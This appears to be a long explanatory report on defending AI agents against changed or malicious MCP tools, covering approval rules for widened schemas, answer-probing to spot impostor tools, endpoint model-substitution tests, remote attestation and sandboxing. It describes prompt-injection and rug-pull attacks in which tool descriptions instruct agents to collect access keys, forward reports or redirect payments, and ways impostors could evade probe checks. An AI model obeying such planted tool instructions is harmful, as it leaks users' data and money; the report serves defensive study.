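SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule prompt the user about equally often, but for different changes. Of the 1,197 changes to input schemas, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened at least one argument. The compatibility rule would accept all 412 without a prompt, but would prompt the user for changes that only removed options.

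All four rules also require approval for the 907 new tools. With those included, SchemaCaps needs 1,552 approvals and a full pin needs 2,911, so the saving falls from 68% to 47%.

The 412 include arguments that hardly matter, because SchemaCaps treats every argument as powerful by default. When Ameur and colleagues judged the arguments by meaning, they found at least 76 compatible changes, about 13% of the 580, that added or widened a powerful one. Many of the 645 prompts may therefore seem pointless to the person answering them, but the study didn't involve users, so it couldn't check this.

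The sample is small and isn't random, so it can't show how common such changes are. The changes were also concentrated in a few servers. A search by argument name flagged 84 compatible changes as adding or widening a powerful argument, all of them in six servers and 62 of them in just two. One of those two servers had added two file-path arguments to 37 tools. The table counts each changed tool, but an application could show all 37 changes in a single dialog and interrupt the user only once.

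Ameur and colleagues also tested the rules on six real widenings, including `shell`. Pinning and SchemaCaps suspended the tool in all six cases, while the compatibility rule suspended it in none. In a separate staged attack, a hidden instruction told the agent to forward reports to an outsider. The agent was a script that always obeyed the instruction, so the attack can show whether the client blocks the call, but not how often a real model would obey.

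None of the four rules can detect a server that changes its behaviour and leaves the definition alone, as `postmark-mcp` did.

### What current products do

In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined how eight products respond when an approved tool's input schema widens. For the products they could run, they wrote a server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session. The server dropped a restriction and added a `webhookUrl`, but kept the tool's name and description.

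| Product | Evidence | Response to a wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | test and source code | sends the new kind of call without comparing schemas |
| MCP Python SDK | test and source code | the same |
| Vercel AI SDK | test and source code | silent by default; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code | source code | keeps the approval, which is tied to the tool's name |
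| Claude Code | documentation | reloads the tools; permission rules match their names |
| Claude Desktop | documentation | could not be determined |
| Cursor | documentation | could not be determined |
| mcp-scan | test and source code | no warning, because it compared only descriptions |

Ameur and colleagues found no product that asks for a new approval in this case. The evidence is strongest for the four products they ran, but three of those are SDKs, whose makers may expect application developers to add the approval step. Claude Desktop and Cursor are closed-source and their documentation doesn't cover the question, so either could have an undocumented check.

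Claude Code does not appear to have added a fresh approval for widened MCP tools. Anthropic (2026) lists dozens of changes to Claude Code's permissions between October 14 and November 10, and none of the new features is such an approval. One new feature does address hidden text. Since October 30, users can't approve a recently blocked call from the permissions menu unless they can read the whole call.

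ChatGPT, which was not in the survey, is stricter for companies. When an administrator approves an MCP server for a workspace, ChatGPT stores a snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs, which OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* calls "frozen". Later changes don't apply until an administrator has reviewed them. ChatGPT shows changes to existing tools alongside the old version, and new tools are off by default. OpenAI says a tool may continue to work if its developer adds an optional argument. Since the snapshot includes inputs, the model should keep using the old ones, but OpenAI doesn't say what would happen if it tried the new argument.

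ChatGPT's public plugins work similarly. A developer who had changed one tool's description asked why users weren't getting the new version (jbrodriguez, in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*). The reply was that even this change needs a new review.

The snapshots inconvenience developers and users. If a server changes so much that old calls fail, its tools can stop working, and ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrator. In *MCP App updates / notification*, Shay-NoodleSeed complains that users then assume the app is broken.

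### How browsers handle extension updates

Chrome has faced the same problem with extensions, small programs that people add to the browser. Extensions update automatically, and most updates need no approval. But if an update asks for a permission that comes with a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission, as Google's *Permission warning guidelines* explain. Chrome doesn't ask again about a permission the user has already granted. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, written for Chrome's developers, adds that the goal is to show as few warnings as possible while keeping them accurate.

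This resembles SchemaCaps, except that the browser itself enforces Chrome's permissions, which Chromium describes as the maximum an extension may have. New code in an update can't exceed them. An MCP input schema limits only what the agent can send, and the server's code can do anything that its machine and accounts allow. An unchanged schema therefore gives much less assurance than an unchanged list of browser permissions. Even in Chrome, an extension that is already allowed to read every page could start sending those pages to a stranger without requesting a new permission.

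Honest developers also lose users because of Chrome's rule. In *Losing 50000 Chrome extension users*, Maddock describes an update that asked for one more permission so that a companion website could open two pop-up windows. The permission covered far more than that, and many users did not accept it. Maddock withdrew the change but lost more users during the 12 hours Google took to approve the withdrawal. Afterwards, the extension asked for the permission only when somebody used the feature that needed it.

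### Every change, or only wider authority?

The wrapper from Trail of Bits holds back every change to a server's configuration, and ETDI would require a new approval for each new version. As with Cursor's fix, no program has to judge which changes are dangerous. A rewritten description would also need approval.

A full pin may also take less attention than it seems to. In the pilot, it required 2,004 approvals for 39 servers over 21 months, or about 2.4 per server each month. Somebody with ten such servers would get about 24 approval requests a month. The true number would be higher, since the sample included at most 20 releases of each server, and the registry census also suggests that changes are common. Still, Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day from Claude Code's ordinary prompts. Prompts about changed tools would add little to that, although the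 person answering them may already be in the habit of clicking yes.

The case for asking less often depends on how much attention people pay:

`share caught = share of harmful changes that cause a prompt × share of those prompts the user refuses`

Suppose a full pin causes a prompt for every harmful change, but a tired user refuses only 5% of those changes, as in the late part of Anthropic's sessions. If fewer prompts kept the user at the early rate of 17%, a selective rule would stop as many harmful changes by prompting for 29% of them, since 0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 0.29. These rates come from shell commands, so the result is only an illustration. Neither rule would stop many harmful changes if users were this inattentive.

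SchemaCaps would not reach 29% if most attackers used the methods seen so far, because it would not have asked for a new approval in either the WhatsApp demonstration or the `postmark-mcp` case. It is better suited to cases where an honest developer adds a powerful argument without thinking about what an agent might do with it.

An application could combine SchemaCaps with a digest of each description, but it would then avoid far fewer approvals. In the pilot, 807 changes affected only a description or title. Adding these to the 645 approvals under SchemaCaps gives about 1,450, at most 28% fewer than a full pin. The remaining reduction comes from changes that only remove options, and a dishonest publisher could change the code at the same time as making one of these.

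A full pin is the better choice for a tool that can read private files or send messages, as long as somebody reads the changes. In a company, one administrator can do this, as in ChatGPT workspaces, so that a thousand employees don't each have to review the same change. If nobody will read the changes, a waiting period for new code and a prompt only when an update would give the tool wider authority would probably protect people better than a dialog they always accept.

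An application can also limit what an approved tool may do, whether or not the tool changes. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that "always allow" normally ignores a call's arguments, so a user who lets an agent search a sales folder has also let it search the whole home directory. The paper's system, ConLeash, offers narrower choices, such as searches in that folder only, and asks again when a call goes beyond them. In 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of 291 such calls. In a study with 16 people, 15 preferred it to the usual prompts. ConLeash assumes that the server is honest, so it can stop an agent from emailing the wrong file, but it can't stop a server from secretly copying the email.

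A proposed update that changes an action's commit hash but keeps the same version tag deserves a close look under any rule, because somebody may have moved the tag. Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* recommends saving manual digest checks for suspicious updates such as this one. It warns that if teams had to verify every digest by hand, many would give up on pinning.

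## Tools on someone else's server, where there is no code to hash

A team can check a suspicious update by hand only if it has the new code, which users of a remote tool never receive. The client can observe only these things:

| What the client observes | What it establishes | Can it stay the same if the code changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | where the client sent its request | Yes |
| Certificate | the machine that replied acts for whoever controls the domain | Yes |
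| Tool definition | what the model reads about the tool | Yes |
| Answers | how the tool responded to particular inputs | Only if the new code gives the same answers to those inputs |

If the operator of `get_weather` added a line of code that recorded every location users ask about, the tool's description, input schema and title would stay the same. The Vercel AI SDK's optional check for changed tools would miss the change, because its source code, which Socket reproduces, computes a digest from only those three fields.

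That leaves the answers. (A client can also time them, which is how Freund came to notice the XZ backdoor, but delays on the network make timing a rough guide for a remote tool.)

### Identifying a tool by its answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, describe software that recognises a tool by how it responds to test inputs, which they call probes. It works like this:

1. When somebody approves the tool, the software generates up to 512 probes that fit the tool's input schema. It sends them to the tool and stores the answers. This collection is the bank.
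2. It puts the answers into a canonical form, which leaves out fields that normally change on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers.
3. Before a later use, it draws a secret random sample of probes from the bank and sends them to every tool that might be the approved one.
4. It scores each new answer against the stored one, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (completely different), and averages the scores for each tool.
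5. It chooses the tool with the lowest average. If even that tool is too far from the stored answers, or another is almost as close, it abstains and leaves the decision to a person or another program.

Often there will be only one candidate, because the operator has replaced the code at the usual address. The software then accepts the tool if its answers are close enough to the stored ones, and abstains otherwise.

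### How many probes it takes

Chen and colleagues prove that choosing the closest tool gives the right one with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes satisfies:

`m > (2/γ²) × ln(2N/δ)`

Here m is the number of probes sent to each candidate, N is the number of candidate tools, including the approved one, and δ is the user's acceptable risk of choosing a wrong tool. The margin, γ, is the smallest gap between a wrong tool's expected average score and the approved tool's. If the approved tool always repeats its stored answers and a wrong tool gives a completely different answer to half of all inputs, γ is 0.5.

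The proof needs only a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. The average of m random scores between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). With N candidates, the chance that any of their averages misses by that much is at most N times as large. As long as every average is within γ/2 of its expected value, no wrong tool can come out closer than the right one. Setting ε to γ/2 and keeping the total risk below δ gives:

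`2N × e^(−mγ²/2) < δ`

Solving this for m gives the bound. With a 5% risk (δ = 0.05), it comes to:

| Margin γ | Candidates N | Probes for each candidate | Calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 48 | 432 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 66 | 5,940 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1,178 | 10,602 |

Testing ten times as many candidates takes only 18 more probes per candidate, because the number of probes grows with the logarithm of N. The margin has a much larger effect. An impostor whose answers are a fifth as different takes about 25 times as many probes to detect.

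The software needs four times as many probes to be equally sure that the cautious rule in step 5 returns the right tool instead of abstaining. For nine candidates and a margin of 0.5, that is 189 probes. If there is only one candidate, the original formula with N = 1 gives the number of probes needed to refuse a replacement, which is 30 for a margin of 0.5 and 738 for a margin of 0.1.

Nobody knows γ in advance because it depends on what an attacker changes. In practice, a user can use the formula to calculate how large a change must be for a given number of probes to detect it reliably. With one candidate and 512 probes, the average score must change by about 0.12. The proof assumes that the probes are random and that one call doesn't affect the next, so it doesn't cover a tool such as a counter that adds one with each call.

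### What ProbeID detected

For their main test, Chen and colleagues used stored answers from real tools. In each of 450 cases, eight impostor tools copied the approved tool's description but gave altered answers. Methods that chose by description were right about one time in nine, no better than guessing. ProbeID was right in 95.6% of cases. In the rest, an impostor's answers were identical to the approved tool's once both were converted to canonical form.

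That result is for a version of ProbeID that had to decide in every case. With at most 12 probes per case and thresholds strict enough for the mathematical guarantee, ProbeID decided in only 15.3% of cases, though it made no errors in those. The researchers had also left out tools that none of the impostors measurably differed from. In this test, checking whether two answers were identical worked just as well as the elaborate scoring.

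In a test closer to ordinary use, a working agent attempted 16 tasks that involved calculators, unit converters and similar tools on live MCP servers. An impostor with the same name and tool definitions replaced each server and altered some answers. The researchers repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find out which answers were wrong.

| Check before using a tool | Wrong answers the agent received | Tasks affected | Test calls |
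|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| ProbeID's scoring, up to 512 probes | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Identical or not, 32 probes | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

The difference between eight and nine tasks is too small to mean much, but the simpler comparison made about a fifteenth as many calls. A wrong conversion changes one number in an answer with several fields. ProbeID gives such an answer a low score, while a strict comparison counts it as completely different, so the strict comparison has a larger margin and needs fewer probes. It does worse when honest answers vary from call to call.

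The benchmark recorded the agent as completing every task, with or without the impostors, so someone watching only that measure would not have known anything was wrong.

All the wrong answers that got past the full check came from two tools. One calculates a property of a matrix that the user has already stored by name. The probes used invented names, so the genuine tool and the impostor both returned a message that no such matrix existed. The other tool converts several quantities at once. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, and none tested a conversion the impostor had altered. More probes of the same kind would not have helped in either case.

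### Changed answers from unchanged versions

Chen and colleagues also installed 16 published MCP servers, pinned each to an exact version and sent the same probes eleven more times over eleven weeks. Answers from seven of the 59 tools they tested changed by more than the normal variation between calls.

Three of the seven were weather tools, whose answers ought to change. Three others changed after the researchers reinstalled the same server versions, because a library that the servers depend on had not been pinned. A lock file would have prevented this. The seventh recommends pages from Amazon's technical documentation. The distance between its answers and the stored ones was 0.10 after one day and reached the maximum of 1.00 by day 55.

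The documentation tool's server ran on the researchers' own machine, at the version they had pinned. But it gets its recommendations from a service that Amazon runs, which the version pin does not cover. Many local servers are also small programs that pass requests from the user's machine to someone else's.

None of these changes is evidence of an attack. When the researchers applied the 32-probe check to the final set of answers, ProbeID refused only three of the seven tools that had changed. Three of the other four had just one stored probe, which is too few to justify a refusal.

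This method works particularly badly for current weather. One tool's readings were at the maximum distance from the stored ones within 24 hours, so a client that accepted only answers similar to the stored ones would have rejected a legitimate tool. A tester could use questions whose answers stay the same, such as whether the tool rejects a city that doesn't exist, but code that falsified only the temperatures would pass.

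### An operator who can see the test

Secrecy matters because an impostor that knew the probes could store the right answers to them. If it gives the right answer to a share ρ of all inputs, chosen in advance, the chance that m secret probes include at least one wrong answer is roughly:

`1 − ρ^m`

An impostor that is right 90% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.9³²) of getting at least one of 32 probes wrong. Whether one wrong answer is enough for a refusal depends on the threshold. In another test, with guaranteed thresholds, replacements that altered one answer in twenty got past the check on 14 of 22 local tools.

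The operator of a remote tool receives every probe sent to it, so after enough checks they have seen the whole secret bank and can prepare answers to it. In the agent test, the software sent the whole bank each time, so a single check would have revealed it. The operator may also be able to recognise a client that sends hundreds of odd requests in a row and respond to it with the tool's old behaviour.

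Some tools are hard to test because testing them has real effects, such as sending email or moving money. Chen and colleagues recommend testing such tools in a sandbox that the tester resets each time. For a remote tool, the operator would have to provide the sandbox and could run different code in it than in the live tool.

Finally, a tool can do harm without changing its answers. `postmark-mcp`, which secretly sent copies of emails, would have passed every probe, and so would the weather tool that records locations.

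### AI models under a fixed name

Language models are often remote tools too. A developer sends a request to a company's web address (an endpoint) and names a model. The company may run that model, a compressed version of it or a different one. Even an honest company may not know that something has changed. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded answers from its model Claude for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one version.

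ProbeID's strict comparison would rarely work here, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. The tester has to compare two collections of answers instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set from the endpoint and another from a copy of the model that they trust. They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). They then calculate:

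`distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B`

If the same model wrote both sets, an answer from set A should be about as similar to one from set B as to another from set A, and the distance between the sets should be near zero. To judge whether a distance is large, the tester can randomly split all the answers into two new sets many times and count how often the distance between the new sets is at least as large.

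With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that a model was compressed or that its output carried a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had released. At the 5% false-alarm rate they used in their simulations, the test would flag one or two of the 31 by chance.

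A user who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can find out with far fewer tokens. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts for which a model gives two possible first tokens almost equal probability. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to its minimum, so the model should always choose the most likely token. But when two tokens are tied, it sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and it then returns the same token every time.

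Three answers to a single prompt are not enough to tell whether an endpoint has changed. An unchanged endpoint that picks evenly between two tokens will give the same one three times in a row 25% of the time (2 × (1/2)³). Chauvin and colleagues therefore used up to five such prompts for each endpoint and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Developers who still had the old name in their programs got the new model. Checking every hour would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, though the researchers had chosen cheap endpoints.

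A detected change is not evidence of cheating, because new hardware can also break a tie and honest companies run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that a tester who compares an endpoint with only one reference setup may mistake a legitimate choice of settings for a substituted model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found large differences in stability between companies that offered a model under the same name, and also within a single company.

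A dishonest company can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, a practice that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to measure. If it does so for one request in ten, a sample of ten answers has a 35% chance of missing the substitute. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that behaviour can't prove two models have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, because different models can behave alike on every test.

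### Remote attestation

A client can get a digest of remote code if hardware on the server computes it. Remote attestation generally takes four steps:

1. As the server starts, a protected part of its hardware hashes the software that the server loads. The result is called a measurement.
2. The hardware signs the measurement, along with a public key belonging to that server. It uses a private key that the server's software can't read.
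3. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of digests it accepts.
4. If they match, the client encrypts its request with the server's public key, so that only the server it has just checked can read it.

Without step 4, an operator could present the attestation from a clean machine and then send the request to another machine running different code.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is a large working example. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that each server can run only code that Apple has signed and the hardware has measured. Nobody can load more code while the server is running, and not even Apple's staff can log in remotely. Apple publishes the measurements in a transparency log, and an iPhone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match a release in that log.

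This is a much stronger check than a web address. If Apple's staff secretly altered the software on a server, the software's measurement would no longer match the log, and iPhones would stop sending requests to that server. Somebody would have to add the altered software to the public log for iPhones to accept it.

The iPhone accepts every server software release in Apple's log, including any that Apple adds later, much as an approval for a publisher covers its future releases. Apple promises to publish the software for inspection within 90 days of logging it, so a harmful release could be in use before outsiders can study it. An AI application could be stricter with a remote tool by storing the measurement of the reviewed release and asking for a new approval whenever the server presents a different measurement, as it would with a local program's digest.

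The client also has to trust the hardware and whoever certifies its keys. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple certified a key that it held outside the protected hardware, it could sign any measurement it liked. Apple tries to make this difficult by taking detailed images of each server's components before sealing the case and inspecting the server again at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. Apple says it has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares the servers. These measures depend on people and procedures that an iPhone can't check.

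In June 2026, an Apple executive announced that Private Cloud Compute would extend to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, according to the Chinese news report *苹果确认采用英伟达GPU 顶级云端AI部署在谷歌云* (新浪网, 2026). A user whose request goes there presumably has to rely on Nvidia's hardware as well as Apple's.

Code can also be faulty even when its measurement is correct. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the discovery of a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute earned a $150,000 reward. Such a flaw lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. A server running the flawed release could still have passed attestation, because it was running the code that Apple had logged.

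The measurement also doesn't cover services that the server contacts. If the operator of `get_weather` used attestation, users could confirm which program was answering them, and researchers could check that it didn't record locations. But the program would still get its forecasts from a weather service, which could change its own code or record the requests.

### Limiting what a tool can reach

An application can also restrict what a tool can do, which reduces the harm if any of these checks fails. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts the permission system of Android phones to local MCP servers. Each server comes with a list of the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user narrows these to particular folders and web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks all other access.

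In the first AgentBound experiment, a malicious server tried to steal a private key from the user's machine. Run normally, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. When AgentBound also blocked the folder that held the key, the server couldn't read it.

The researchers then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It blocked the attacks from eight, failed against five and stopped only some of the attacks from the last. One of the eight servers carried out a rug pull, in which a weather tool changed its description after the third call to add an instruction for the agent to collect access keys from a system file. The application might still have accepted the new description, but the server had no access to that file. AgentBound also stopped a map server that secretly switched to an attacker's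 address.

The attacks that got through used access the user had already granted or acted only on the model. In one, the description of a tool for telling the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments. A different tool, which had permission to make payments, made them. The WhatsApp demonstration worked the same way. `postmark-mcp` would probably have got through too, because an email tool must be able to send email and the hidden copy only added a recipient.

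This protection adds little delay. Starting a server took up to about 0.4 seconds longer, and the operations the researchers timed took less than a thousandth of a second longer on average. Writing the permission lists is more work, so the researchers had a language model draft one for each of the 296 most popular servers they could download. They sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers. Only 21 gave a definite verdict, and 17 of those said the draft was correct. The researchers also examined 48 servers by hand, and the drafts agreed with the researchers' lists on 96% of individual permissions.

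AgentBound limits what a server can do but doesn't check whether its code has changed. The container downloads the server's package before the network restrictions take effect, so malicious code that runs during installation could still contact the package's author. It also looks up each permitted domain name once, at the start, and allows connections to whichever machines the name points to, so whoever controls the name can still choose the machine.

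A container on the user's computer can't confine a remote server, because the server runs on its operator's machines. The user can still limit the server's access to other accounts. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends that each user log in separately and grant narrow permissions, which an administrator can withdraw for one person without affecting the rest. For example, a user might let a remote scheduling tool read their calendar but not their email. If the tool's operator later turned dishonest, they could copy the calendar but couldn't use the tool's access to read the email.

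The agent can still hand over the email itself. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tests permission checks on individual tool calls and identifies this as one of their limits. The checks can refuse a forbidden destination, but they can't inspect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to a permitted one. A remote translation tool, for example, has to receive the text it translates. If the text is a confidential contract, the operator gets a copy however few permissions the tool has. A user who can't accept that would have to use a translation program on their own machine.
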